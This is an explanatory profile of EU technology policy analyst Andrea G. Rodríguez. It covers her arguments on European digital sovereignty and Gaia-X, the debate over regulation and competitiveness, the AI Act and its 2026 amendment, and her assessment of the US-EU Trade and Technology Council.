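# Andrea G. Rodríguez on EU AI governance and digital sovereignty

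## Her career and the EU rules she writes about

Andrea G. Rodríguez, who also publishes as Andrea García Rodríguez, is a Spanish technology policy analyst. She writes about digital sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to decide and act for itself in digital matters, and about EU rules on artificial intelligence and Europe's dealings with the United States over them. She also writes about protecting European data from quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. Most of her publications that carry a date come from her years as Lead Digital Policy Analyst at the European Policy Centre (EPC), a think tank in Brussels. CEPS, another Brussels think tank, now lists her as an Associate Research Fellow and the EPC as a former employer.

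She came to technology from international relations and security studies. According to the European Policy Centre, she took a bachelor's degree in international relations at the Complutense University of Madrid, with stays in Prague and Taipei. She then took a joint master's in security, intelligence and strategic studies at the University of Glasgow, Dublin City University and Charles University in Prague. After that she worked at CIDOB, the Barcelona Centre for International Affairs, where she led research for the Global Observatory of Urban Artificial Intelligence, a project on how cities use AI. NATO chose her as one of 14 young leaders to advise on its NATO 2030 review, and she sat on the programme committee of CYBERSEC, a European cybersecurity conference.

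CEPS gives no date for her move, but she was still at the European Policy Centre (EPC) after Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave her State of the Union speech in September 2023. The EPC introduced Rodríguez by her old title in a podcast about the speech. Today she leads ImpaQT and chairs its governing board. The OECD described ImpaQT in a speaker biography as a consortium in Delft that demonstrates interoperable quantum technology, meaning equipment from different makers that works together. She also leads QUST, a network of quantum and semiconductor organisations in the Dutch province of South Holland, and teaches cybersecurity at the Catholic University of Lille. She takes part in working groups at NATO's science and technology arm and at CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, though CEPS does not say what she works on there.

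The Delft post gives her a professional stake in an industry she used to write about from outside. It does not appear in her biographies from the EPC years, so she probably took it after her main quantum papers.

### What she has published

Her most extensive work as sole author is a set of policy papers and commentaries on security. The best known in her later employers' field is *A quantum cybersecurity agenda for Europe*, which the EPC published in July 2023. She had earlier written an essay on digital sovereignty in 2021 and a commentary on the cyber side of the war in Ukraine, which the Brussels office of the UK Law Societies republished in May 2022. In her one substantial co-written paper, *The US-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2023), she and Burwell assessed what the transatlantic forum, set up in 2021, had achieved on data and technology.

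She also writes in Spanish. The foreign affairs magazine *Política Exterior* published her "Una política digital dual para la UE" ("A dual digital policy for the EU") in July 2022. The Catalan journal *Revista IDEES* published her article on governing quantum technology in Europe in Spanish, as *Retos para la gobernanza de las tecnologías cuánticas en Europa*, and in English. The article is undated, but it cites a newspaper article of 30 April 2023 and the journal gives her EPC title, so it dates from between that spring and her departure from the EPC. TRENDS, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, credits her with one "insight" and one publication.

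The rest of the record consists of events and an interview. In June 2022, according to the European Policy Centre, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, invited her to a session of its inquiry into digital fraud. The same month she spoke at EuroDIG, a European conference on internet governance, about the global effects of Europe's attempts at digital sovereignty. That autumn she joined a transatlantic quantum workshop in Munich and, according to the European Policy Centre, gave the news site EURACTIV an interview about the six sites the Commission had picked for Europe's first quantum computers.

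More of these titles are about cybersecurity and quantum technology than about AI. Her EPC colleague Georg Riekeles published commentaries on AI in 2023, one of them with Max von Thun, but their arguments about regulation and Big Tech are not evidence of her views.

### Think tanks and the making of EU law

A think tank employs analysts who follow a policy area, publish recommendations, and bring officials, companies and researchers together, but it has no vote on laws. The paper with Burwell, for example, grew out of workshops and interviews in a series that the EPC ran with the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, to connect American and European participants on the forum's agenda.

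The EPC organised its quantum work as a task force of people from industry and policymaking. In a March 2023 paper that Rodríguez helped research but did not write, the European Policy Centre (2023) acknowledged Quantum Delta NL, the Dutch quantum programme, as a founding partner that supported the project. A director of Quantum Delta NL also appeared beside her on the podcast. There is no sign that a funder dictated a conclusion, but when a think tank calls for more investment in quantum technology, it matters that likely beneficiaries helped pay for the discussion.

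The laws that such papers are meant to influence pass through three institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The proposal then needs the agreement of the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the 27 national governments sit. Each settles its own position, and their negotiators then meet with the Commission in three-way talks called trilogues. The compromise goes back to both bodies for a final vote.

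The law that amended the AI Act in 2026, usually called the AI Omnibus, went through the legislative process unusually fast. The Commission submitted it on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Regulations* (2026). The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, according to a Fudan University commentary, and the Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved the compromise on 16 June, a vote recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council did so on 29 June.

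The two institutions signed the text on 8 July, according to its entry in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a data protection think tank, reports that it was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The amendment took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force.

### The AI Act

The AI Act took more than three years to become law. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, according to a draft report by the European Parliament (2021). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the date of the final text as 13 June 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Rodríguez's EPC work that carries a date is from 2022 and 2023, so she was writing about a draft, and some of what she discussed changed before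 it became law.

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every EU member state without the need for a national law. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they place an AI system or model on the EU market. It exempts systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and research that takes place before a product's release.

The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for, so the same technique, such as face recognition, can fall under different rules. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of questions and answers on the law, explains that unlocking a phone with one's face stays unregulated. Software that identifies a shoplifter from old footage is high-risk. Police may not use live face recognition on a crowd in a public place, apart from narrow exceptions such as the search for a missing person, which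 need approval from a judge or an independent authority.

The European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices outright. One is social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment.
- **High risk.** Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is an example. Its provider must assess and reduce risks, use good-quality data, keep logs, document the system, and make human oversight possible. Before selling it, the provider must also put it through a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements.
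- **Transparency risk.** A chatbot's users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Spam filters fall here, along with the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU, and the Act adds no duties for them.

Both the makers and the users of high-risk systems have duties. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool, for instance, has to follow the instructions, monitor how the tool works and assign a competent person to oversee it.

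Sorting by purpose works badly for a model that can write code, answer medical questions and draft contracts, because it has no single purpose. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Earlier drafts and debates called them "foundation models". Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give necessary information to companies that build on the model, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement.

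Providers of the most advanced models, those that could pose "systemic risks", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Commission's examples of such risks include large-scale cyberattacks, escape from human control and help with chemical or biological attacks. The law presumes these risks when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. A provider may argue that a model above this threshold is not among the most advanced, and the Commission may designate a model below it as posing systemic risks. One way to comply with these duties is to follow a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drew up.

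National authorities police most AI systems in their own countries, while the AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The duties on those models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), Euronews described the change as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator. Euronews was judging the Office's legal powers on the first day they existed, before the Office had used any of them.

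The 2026 amendment gave the Office sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group made both, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. National authorities still oversee such systems in some areas, including law enforcement, border management, courts and financial institutions, according to a Council statement that the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, published as *Artificial Intelligence*.

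The more urgent part of the amendment delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, six days after the new law took effect. The delay was needed because technical standards were late. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, and the two bodies missed the August 2025 deadline. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but without one it has to work out for itself what "adequate" risk management means.

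The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the original dates. The amendment postponed both sets of high-risk rules and the deadline for national "sandboxes", where companies can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. It also added a ban and extended the deadline for marking existing generative systems' output as artificial by four months.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
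|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency rules | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but 2 December 2026 for marking by generative systems already on the market |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
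| High-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's new ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission marked the ban's first day with *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), Luiza Jarovsky, who writes a newsletter on AI law, put the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for failing to mark AI-generated content is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

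The Parliament's political groups disagreed over whether the amendment had gone too far or not far enough. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the conservative ECR group said it would abstain because the text did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The liberal Renew group and two groups further to the right also wanted more simplification. The Greens and the Left welcomed the new ban but saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

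## Her case for European digital sovereignty

Rodríguez made her case for digital sovereignty in April 2021, in a two-page essay for the yearbook of CIDOB (2021), where she then worked. Brussels was already debating how digitally sovereign Europe could become. She argued that the member states had come to treat the question as strategic for three reasons: foreign companies held sensitive European data, Silicon Valley had built a business on exploiting personal data, and China was rising as a technological power.

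Chinese firms had a foothold in Europe's telecommunications, and a few American firms dominated cloud storage, the rental of space on a company's remote computers. Rodríguez describes both as security risks because sensitive information could leak through them. Europe depended on these foreign firms because it had no big technology companies of its own.

Rodríguez's view of Silicon Valley follows that of Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar whose 2019 book popularised the term "surveillance capitalism" for the business of collecting, processing and selling data about people. Rodríguez thinks this business harms individual rights and the security of states. She writes that the power it gave to a handful of firms revived the European debate on regulation and led to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, and later to the 2020 package on digital services.

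Rodríguez argues that China is trying to use mass surveillance and AI to make up for a lack of free information. In democracies, information moves freely, which helps governments learn what citizens want and helps companies innovate. Censorship cuts authoritarian governments off from that knowledge, which used to be a serious weakness. Surveillance and AI would let the Chinese state detect what people want without letting them speak freely. China can then present its centralised model abroad as a workable alternative to liberal democracy. Rodríguez offers no evidence that the method works, and she calls China's lead in AI "at least apparent".

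These problems need different remedies. A privacy law can restrain what Google does with a European's data, but the data may stay on Google's computers. Using a European cloud company would move the data off those computers, but the company could still sell it to advertisers. She therefore has a good reason to want both rules and European technology, though the essay never makes this argument explicitly.

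### Strategic autonomy and the middle position

The essay's central idea is strategic autonomy, which Rodríguez defines as having enough room to act and enough essential capacity, without relying on third parties, for political, economic and social life to go on normally. A dependency is a problem only if it limits Europe's ability to choose. By that standard, a German firm can buy American software as long as Europe could manage without it.

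She argues that Europe needs capacities in four areas: institutions, infrastructure, society and new technologies. European institutions should correct failures in digital markets and legislate while a technology is still developing, so that they can guide it. Europe should protect its infrastructure, above all its critical networks, and have European-made alternatives in the most important sectors. The aim for society is a digital future that protects people's rights and freedoms. Europe also has to start early on the next technologies, or it will keep adapting to what others have built in their own way.

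Five years later, *The Geopolitics of the Digital Revolution* (Otero Iglesias and Rodríguez Gordo, 2026), a study from IE University in Madrid, gave a similar list: the power to set norms, control over the layers of technology, resilient infrastructure, and the ability to keep the economic benefits of data and AI. Rodríguez writes about security and rights but hardly at all about who keeps these economic benefits. This is a gap in her essay, because profits from current cloud services help fund future ones.

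Rodríguez wants Europe to take an autonomous middle position and mediate between a "hypercentralised" Chinese model and a "decentralised" American one. She argues that this is the only way Europe can establish itself as a middle-ranking digital power and gain the freedom to protect its security and way of life. The labels fit the role of the state, since Beijing directs its technology industry far more than Washington does. But she complains in the same essay that a few hands in California hold massive power, so the labels fit the market badly. She also does not explain what Europe would mediate, or why either side would accept a mediator that depends on both of them.

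She thought that by 2021 the EU had done well in two respects. It had protected people's rights online, and she cited its initiatives against disinformation and the newly proposed AI Act. It had also coordinated its members on cyber-resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, through a network security directive known as NIS and its update, NIS2. But it lacked technological capacity, which she believed money alone would not supply. The member states also needed more debate and a common strategy, and should then fund work to close the gaps they had identified, starting with those that mattered most for cyber-resilience.

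A year later she gave more weight to partners. She told a conference panel that "we can't do everything ourselves", according to EuroDIG's *Digital sovereignty* (2022), a live-captioned transcript that is incomplete where the audio failed. She described digital sovereignty as two jobs, filling gaps and building bridges. The gaps were in infrastructure such as fibre-optic and 5G coverage. The bridges would connect researchers with policymakers and public bodies with companies. Digital Watch's summary, *Digital sovereignty* (2022), also includes bridges between the EU and other important countries. She thought Europe had concentrated on the gaps. The "dual" policy in the title of her *Política Exterior* article, published ten days later, suggests the same pairing.

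The emphasis on partners is consistent with the 2021 definition, which requires independence only in essential capacities. But she did not specify on the panel which capacities are essential either. She did reject China's "cyber sovereignty", which extends a state's control over its territory to the online world, as a very dangerous approach. She asked what safeguards would protect internet freedoms if every state had full control over what happens online within its borders.

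### Gaia-X

Her main example of missing capacity was Gaia-X, a cloud project. France and Germany launched it in 2019 to reduce dependence on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Data economy* recounts. The plan was a "federated" cloud, in which many companies keep their own data centres and link them through common rules. Rodríguez called the project promising but saw two defects.

Rodríguez thought one problem with Gaia-X was that it began as a Franco-German initiative rather than a European one. She thought this could be fixed, but saw it as a sign that some countries would pursue autonomy by their own means while others would not, and that the EU was too slow to start projects itself. Gaia-X's membership broadened quickly, growing from 22 members in two countries to more than 300 in 25 by early 2022, according to Edge Infrastructure Review, a trade publication.

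The other defect Rodríguez identified was the participation of large American companies such as Amazon and Google, though she also saw a benefit in it. She cited the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread beyond Europe because foreign firms adopt them to keep access to the EU market. She hoped Europe could use Gaia-X to advance digital rights abroad and help change how these companies work internally.

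The American presence could in principle be both a weakness and an opportunity, but the Brussels effect depends on law. A company that breaks the GDPR risks fines and the loss of its European business, so it may find it cheaper to apply one standard everywhere. Gaia-X, as an association, could not fine Amazon or shut it out of the market, and a member that disliked a proposed standard could argue for a weaker one from the inside. For both of Rodríguez's claims to hold, Europe would have had to keep the American firms out of the drafting and make compliance a condition of something they wanted, such as government contracts.

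Gaia-X then developed more as she had feared than as she had hoped. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left over the project's direction, Computer Weekly reported in *Gaia-X founding member Scaleway exits project over misgivings about its future direction*. European companies held most of the board seats, but ITPro's *Gaia-X* pointed out that trade bodies on the board, such as CISPE and Bitkom, also represented the interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In berthub.eu's *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned*, the Dutch technologist Bert Hubert objected that such members had nothing to gain from creating new European competitors. He also went through a catalogue of "Gaia-X compliant" services, which listed "Private Cloud" hundreds of times, and could not find out what standard the label stood for.

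The Americans were only part of the problem. ITPro reported that Deutsche Telekom and Orange, two of Europe's largest telecoms companies, were building closer ties with Google at the time. AI Now Institute's *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed*, an interview with former Gaia-X chief executive Francesco Bonfiglio, describes bitter battles between members and a fall in Europe's share of the cloud market. Bonfiglio remains optimistic that Europe can offer something different.

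Gaia-X writes rules and standards and certifies that other companies' systems meet them. It has built no data centres and sells no cloud services, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. It later also aimed to connect "data spaces", in which organisations share data under common rules. In October 2026 its chief executive, Ulrich Ahle, told El Español that data spaces must survive when the public money runs out (*Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X)*, 2026). By November the association had pushed the connection of data spaces into the background, according to El Español (*Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos*, 2026). It planned to spend 2027 putting its technology into production and applying it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

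Rodríguez's hope has had one partial success. Gaia-X, a European data initiative, has expanded to Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Canada. But these are partner countries, and there is no sign that membership changed how Amazon or Google operate.

### Does regulation build capacity or hold it back?

Rodríguez believes regulation and technological capacity complement each other, with Europe legislating to protect people and steer technology while also building its own. Many critics think the rules make that technology harder to build. At EuroDIG, she had a chance to answer them when the moderator asked whether policymakers understood the risks of badly implemented regulation. She passed the question to Jaromír Novák, an adviser to the Czech industry minister, and the discussion never came back to her.

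Her fellow panellists were sceptical. Novák expected internet regulation to be "a total mess" within two or three years. Johannes Thumfart, a researcher on law and technology, said that large American and Chinese companies could afford to comply and small European ones could not. He added that politicians give up almost nothing by regulating. But he also supported the other side of the dispute, saying that the real threat to Europe's digital sovereignty was its own lack of investment in infrastructure, not American technology companies.

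Guinea and Sharma (2025) make a fuller case against the rules in *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*, published by the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank that favours open trade. They count nearly 100 EU laws on technology, totalling thousands of pages. They argue that these laws restrict the use of digital technology, and that firms become less productive when they use less of it. In 1990 European and American workers each produced about $53 an hour. Americans now produce nearly $15 an hour more.

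This argument applies most strongly to small firms. In 2022 only 4% of the EU's small and medium-sized companies, which make up 99% of European businesses, made very intensive use of digital tools, compared with 30% of large ones. If compliance is a fixed cost, large firms can spread it over more sales, so it falls hardest on the smaller companies that are already behind in using digital tools.

Still, the number of laws is a poor measure of their burden, and the link between digital tools and productivity could run in either direction, because productive firms can afford more tools. Guinea and Sharma say Europe's technology sector contributes less to its economy than America's does mainly because of insufficient investment. In the late 1990s, computers, cables and similar equipment made up 4 to 5% of non-residential investment in the US and in the 12 EU countries they compare. By 2015–2020,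 that share had risen by almost 16 percentage points in the US and by 3 in Europe. Most of those years came before the GDPR took effect in 2018, and all came before the AI Act, so neither law can explain much of the gap.

In *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2025) calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. She blames the EU's lag in AI on a still-fragmented digital market, too little venture capital willing to take risks, and dependence on foreign cloud providers. In 2023 AI companies in the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital, against $68 billion in the US and $15 billion in China. American developers have produced 73% of the world's foundation models since 2017, and Chinese developers 15%. She attributes the US and Chinese lead to state-backed investment, computing power and close cooperation between government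 and industry, not to looser rules.

The timing also supports Csernatoni's argument, since the AI Act was not yet in force in 2023. But investors could see it coming, and she concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, deters founders and investors before they begin, which partly supports ECIPE's case. On these figures, regulation seems to hold Europe back but not to be the main reason for its weakness. Simpler rules would help small firms, but Europe would still be short of capital and computing power.

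A deeper disagreement is over whether Europe needs to build its own technology at all. Guinea and Sharma's first recommendation is to embrace digital trade, partly so that European firms can get technology from outside the EU. That is sensible advice for a company choosing a cloud provider today. Rodríguez would have to reply with a security argument, which doesn't depend on a European cloud being cheaper or better, but someone would still have to pay for that cloud. Csernatoni cites an estimate by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, that full digital independence would cost €300 billion over ten years. Rodríguez's essay includes neither a cost estimate nor a plan for raising the money.

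Her diagnosis of dependence has held up well. In the cloud, at least, Europe depends overwhelmingly on American companies. They controlled two-thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, and the distribution in Europe was similar. Amazon had 30% of the world market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, while Chinese providers had around 6%. Csernatoni puts the three American companies at nearly 70% of the European market and the largest European provider at 2%.

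Her view that rules are not enough is now widely shared as well. *Beyond LEGO* (2025), from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, calls for combining regulation and a wider range of suppliers with targeted investment in European alternatives. Otero Iglesias and Rodríguez Gordo go further than she did in 2021 by counting the ability to enforce one's own laws without the threat of retaliation as part of sovereignty. They point out that EU enforcement against large platforms has set off a political backlash in the US. Rodríguez had treated rule-making as something Europe already did well. If foreign suppliers or their governments can deter enforcement, a lack of capacity weakens the rules too.

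EU politicians now make arguments similar to hers. In June 2026, a special committee of the European Parliament urged the EU to depend less on foreign-controlled technology in critical sectors, according to *El Parlamento insta a la UE a reducir su dependencia* (Barcos, 2026). By September, Brussels wanted its own capabilities in chips, cloud computing and AI, Muñoz (2026) reported in *El País* (*Europe does not want to depend on foreign technology*). *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (Euronews, 2026) reports that members of the Parliament want the Cloud and AI Development Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow.

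The Commission's plans are more modest than the talk of digital sovereignty. *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), a survey for the German news site netzpolitik.org, finds that the Commission is now focusing on industrial uses of AI instead of developing top European models. Its plans for sovereign clouds could also still admit American companies. Gaia-X raised the same question about American participation, but a law can attach binding conditions to their entry, which Gaia-X could not.

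## The AI Act and cooperation with the United States on AI

EU rules on cloud services and AI strongly affect American companies, so the US government cares what they contain. In April 2023, Rodríguez and Frances Burwell of the Atlantic Council assessed the US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC), where the two sides discussed such matters. They judged the results of its first three meetings to be mixed. In their view, the TTC had helped the EU and the US agree on what AI should be for, but it had hardly addressed their legal disputes, and its work on AI had perhaps started too late.

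The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, an employers' organisation, and the aircraft maker Boeing supported the EPC's share of the project behind the paper, though the authors state that the views are theirs alone. Burwell was also a senior director at the consultancy McLarty Associates. The paper does not name the participants in its workshops and interviews or report how many held each view, so its claims about what "stakeholders" wanted from the TTC are hard to check. Companies that trade across the Atlantic have an obvious interest in fewer differences between EU and US rules.

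The EU and the United States joined the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) for different reasons. By the spring of 2021, the European Commission had proposed laws on online platforms and AI. It hoped the TTC would ease trade tensions and promote common approaches to digital and green policy. The Biden administration had no settled technology agenda yet and mainly wanted to repair relations with Europe and enlist it against China.

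### Agreement on aims without common rules

The TTC worked by two principles, "values alignment" and "regulatory autonomy". Values alignment means agreeing on the aims a technology should serve without agreeing on binding rules. Rodríguez and Burwell use "regulatory autonomy" in two senses. As a principle of the TTC, it means that the EU and the US each keep their own rules. Elsewhere they write that the TTC itself lacks regulatory autonomy, meaning that it has no power to make rules. Neither government had promised to change its laws because of TTC discussions.

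This kept the sharpest disputes off the formal agenda, including those over the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, which regulate online platforms, and over American subsidies for electric cars and renewable energy in the Inflation Reduction Act. Ministers raised these subjects at meetings, but Rodríguez and Burwell could not tell whether the talks had helped resolve any of the disputes.

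They found three conditions for success. The EU and the US need a shared vision of how people should use a technology, such as that nobody should use AI for social scoring. They also need a shared sense of outside threat, which China provided from the start and Russia reinforced by invading Ukraine. And they have to work on future problems instead of reacting to existing laws, because governments rarely give up a law, or even a proposal, under foreign pressure.

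The TTC's plan for AI and its work on the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a 2022 pledge to keep the internet open and free, met all three conditions. The attempt to talk the EU out of its platform laws met neither the first nor the third. The conditions fit these few cases, but the authors drew them from the same cases, and two conditions were missing at once in the platform dispute. The record up to 2023 is therefore not enough to establish which condition matters most, or whether cooperation could survive the loss of one.

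### The Joint AI Roadmap

The EU and the US issued the Joint AI Roadmap at the TTC's meeting in College Park, Maryland, in December 2022. Its three parts covered common definitions, the tracking of present and emerging risks, and technical standards. Experts would agree on the meaning of terms such as "trustworthy", "harm", "bias" and "robustness", build a shared collection of methods for measuring AI systems, and study existing standards.

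The EU and the US both wanted to protect democratic values and fundamental rights, and both thought rules should depend on risk. The EU had its draft AI Act. The US had the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five non-binding principles. Rodríguez and Burwell hoped for a transatlantic "trustworthy AI area" that would show the advantages of democratically governed AI over the Chinese model. They warned that shared values would not be enough, because differences in the two sides' rules could still obstruct trade in AI products.

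They counted the roadmap as one of the TTC's two successes but wrote that it might have come too late. The two sides issued their joint statement from College Park on 5 December 2022, and the Council of the EU announced its position on the AI Act the next day. The European Parliament was expected to follow within months. From then on, the Act would define "risk" in Europe, whatever the TTC's experts agreed.

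The two judgements are compatible if the roadmap's main value was as a model for other technologies. Rodríguez and Burwell suggest this when they write that the same method could work for quantum computing or low-orbit satellites, where few laws existed. For AI itself, they put most hope in technical standards, which American and European experts could work on together in international standards bodies while their governments kept different laws. The roadmap included praise for such cooperation but no commitment to it.

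### Would "high risk" mean the same on both sides?

Rodríguez and Burwell wrote that a test in the months ahead would be whether the AI Act defined "high risk" in a way compatible with the TTC's discussions. They expected the TTC to weaken if the final law left little room for cooperation. The Europeans would want the TTC to adopt definitions that echoed the Act, while the Americans would need their own definitions that could work alongside the European ones.

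An example that is not in the paper shows how much this test leaves open. Suppose a company sells employers in Munich and Chicago software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. In the EU, the AI Act classes the software as high-risk because of its purpose. Once the delayed rules apply in December 2027, the company must complete a conformity assessment before selling it there, and the employer in Munich will have duties too. Good test results won't change this classification, because the software ranks people.

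In Chicago, the company can choose whether to follow the NIST framework. If it does, it assigns responsibilities internally, works out whom the software could harm, measures the harm, and decides what to do about it. NIST calls these steps govern, map, measure and manage. The company might find that its software rejects older applicants too often and fix the problem. But the framework contains no legal class of high-risk systems, and nobody can fine the company for ignoring it. American laws against discrimination in hiring apply whether or not an employer uses AI.

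A common definition of "bias" would save this company money, because it could run one test and use the results in both cities, but it would not give the company the same duties in both. Rodríguez and Burwell do not say whether compatibility means common vocabulary and measurements or common duties. If they meant the former, the TTC had a fair chance of meeting its own standard. Common duties would have required a new American law or a much weaker European one.

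Shared terms would not have settled some of the practical problems with the European draft. ECIPE's *Europe against the machine*, a commentary on the proposal, asked when a system that keeps learning would need testing again, and whether its developer or its user would be responsible. In *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*, Yadav criticised the law's rigid categories. With fixed categories, a company knows in advance which rules it faces, but a careful CV tool and a careless one are treated as equally risky. Under NIST's approach, the company assesses the particular system, but this means it judges its own product.

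### The dilemma and the five recommendations

The TTC did best where no law had to change, but the people whose support it needed wanted it to settle disputes over law. Rodríguez and Burwell call this its dilemma. They expected business support to become crucial if the 2024 US election weakened political support, but businesses cared most about the rules that the TTC avoided. They conclude, "Values alignment is insufficient for success if regulatory autonomy is absolute". Here "autonomy" means each side's insistence on its own rules.

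They made five recommendations. The TTC should treat AI as a test case. It should also take up other subjects the two sides already agreed on, above all cybersecurity, including post-quantum encryption. It should try one or two ambitious projects, such as a joint approach to the metaverse or to satellite orbits. It should oversee the special task forces on disputes such as the one over American subsidies. And it should take its work to international forums with "like-minded" governments, those that share EU and US values.

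The authors wanted experts and senior officials to work on AI definitions at once, before the trilogues on the AI Act began, but doubted that the experts could agree in time to influence the law. They were recommending a last attempt that they already expected to fail, though it is hard to see what else they could have advised in April 2023.

Their advice on alliances was more promising. They suggested discussing the TTC's results at the OECD, the Internet Governance Forum and the UN General Assembly, and setting AI standards with other democracies. They wanted the EU to activate its trade and technology council with India, which had been agreed but was not yet operating. They also urged more diplomacy towards countries between democracy and autocracy, many of which have good relations with China and Russia.

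The paper ends by urging the TTC to address regulatory differences through "oversight or direct discussion", but this still does not solve the dilemma, because the TTC has no legal powers and may discuss a law for years without changing it. A deal on the platform laws would have required concessions, and Rodríguez and Burwell do not say what either side might have offered.

### Her other writing on AI policy

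Rodríguez returned to the importance of timing in her article for *Revista IDEES*. She argued that experts had long pointed out AI's potential for industry, but that the EU had lacked urgency and acted late. As a result, she wrote, none of the world's 30 leading AI companies by stock market value had its headquarters in the EU. She wanted the EU to coordinate earlier on quantum technology, so that it could influence rules worldwide and set standards with like-minded countries.

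Her model is the Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission and the member states agreed in 2018. It encouraged each country to write a national AI strategy with investment goals, under the Commission's supervision. It also called for shared European data spaces, AI education and a network of research centres. Rodríguez considers the plan a success because 23 of the 27 member states had published strategies by 2022 and were putting them into practice on schedule. That shows that governments did what they had promised, but not that the strategies made European companies stronger. Her own figure on the top 30 is a reason to doubt that they did, though four years is a short time to build a large company.

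Under either form of her name, Rodríguez does not appear to have published a statement on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which have become a central part of the law, or on the Act's enforcement. The 2023 paper uses the term "general-purpose technologies" for broad fields with both military and commercial uses, such as AI and quantum technology. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the Act's success depends on effective enforcement and on cooperation inside and outside Europe. Of these two subjects, Rodríguez has written only about cooperation.

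### What happened after 2023

Rodríguez and Burwell expected the AI Act to become law in late 2023 or early 2024, a few months before it did. They also wrote that the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages, "will establish broader protection". Euronews reported that the Commission later took the directive off its work programme for 2025 because negotiations had made too little progress. Some members of the Parliament objected, but the Parliament was divided over whether Europe needed it.

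The work on definitions went faster than they had feared. In May 2023 the EU and the US published a first list of 65 shared AI terms. The AI Act's definition of an AI system stays close to one that the OECD countries, including the United States, agreed on that year. A wider forum thus helped with the basic vocabulary, as the paper's fifth recommendation would suggest. The TTC also hosted discussion of a voluntary code of conduct for AI, according to Euractiv's *The Tech Brief*, and the G7 group of large democracies adopted such a code in October 2023. But legal duties remain far apart, because the Act's "high risk" category still has no counterpart in federal law that binds American companies.

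The TTC survived the change of government in Washington only briefly, if at all. Its ministers met for the sixth time in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. Donald Trump won the election that November, and no ministerial meeting followed in 2025. The two sides negotiated that summer's trade deal outside the TTC. Rodríguez and Burwell were right to see the election as a danger, but their remedy, more support from business, looks weak in hindsight because the TTC depended on the political will of both governments, and companies could not substitute for either one.

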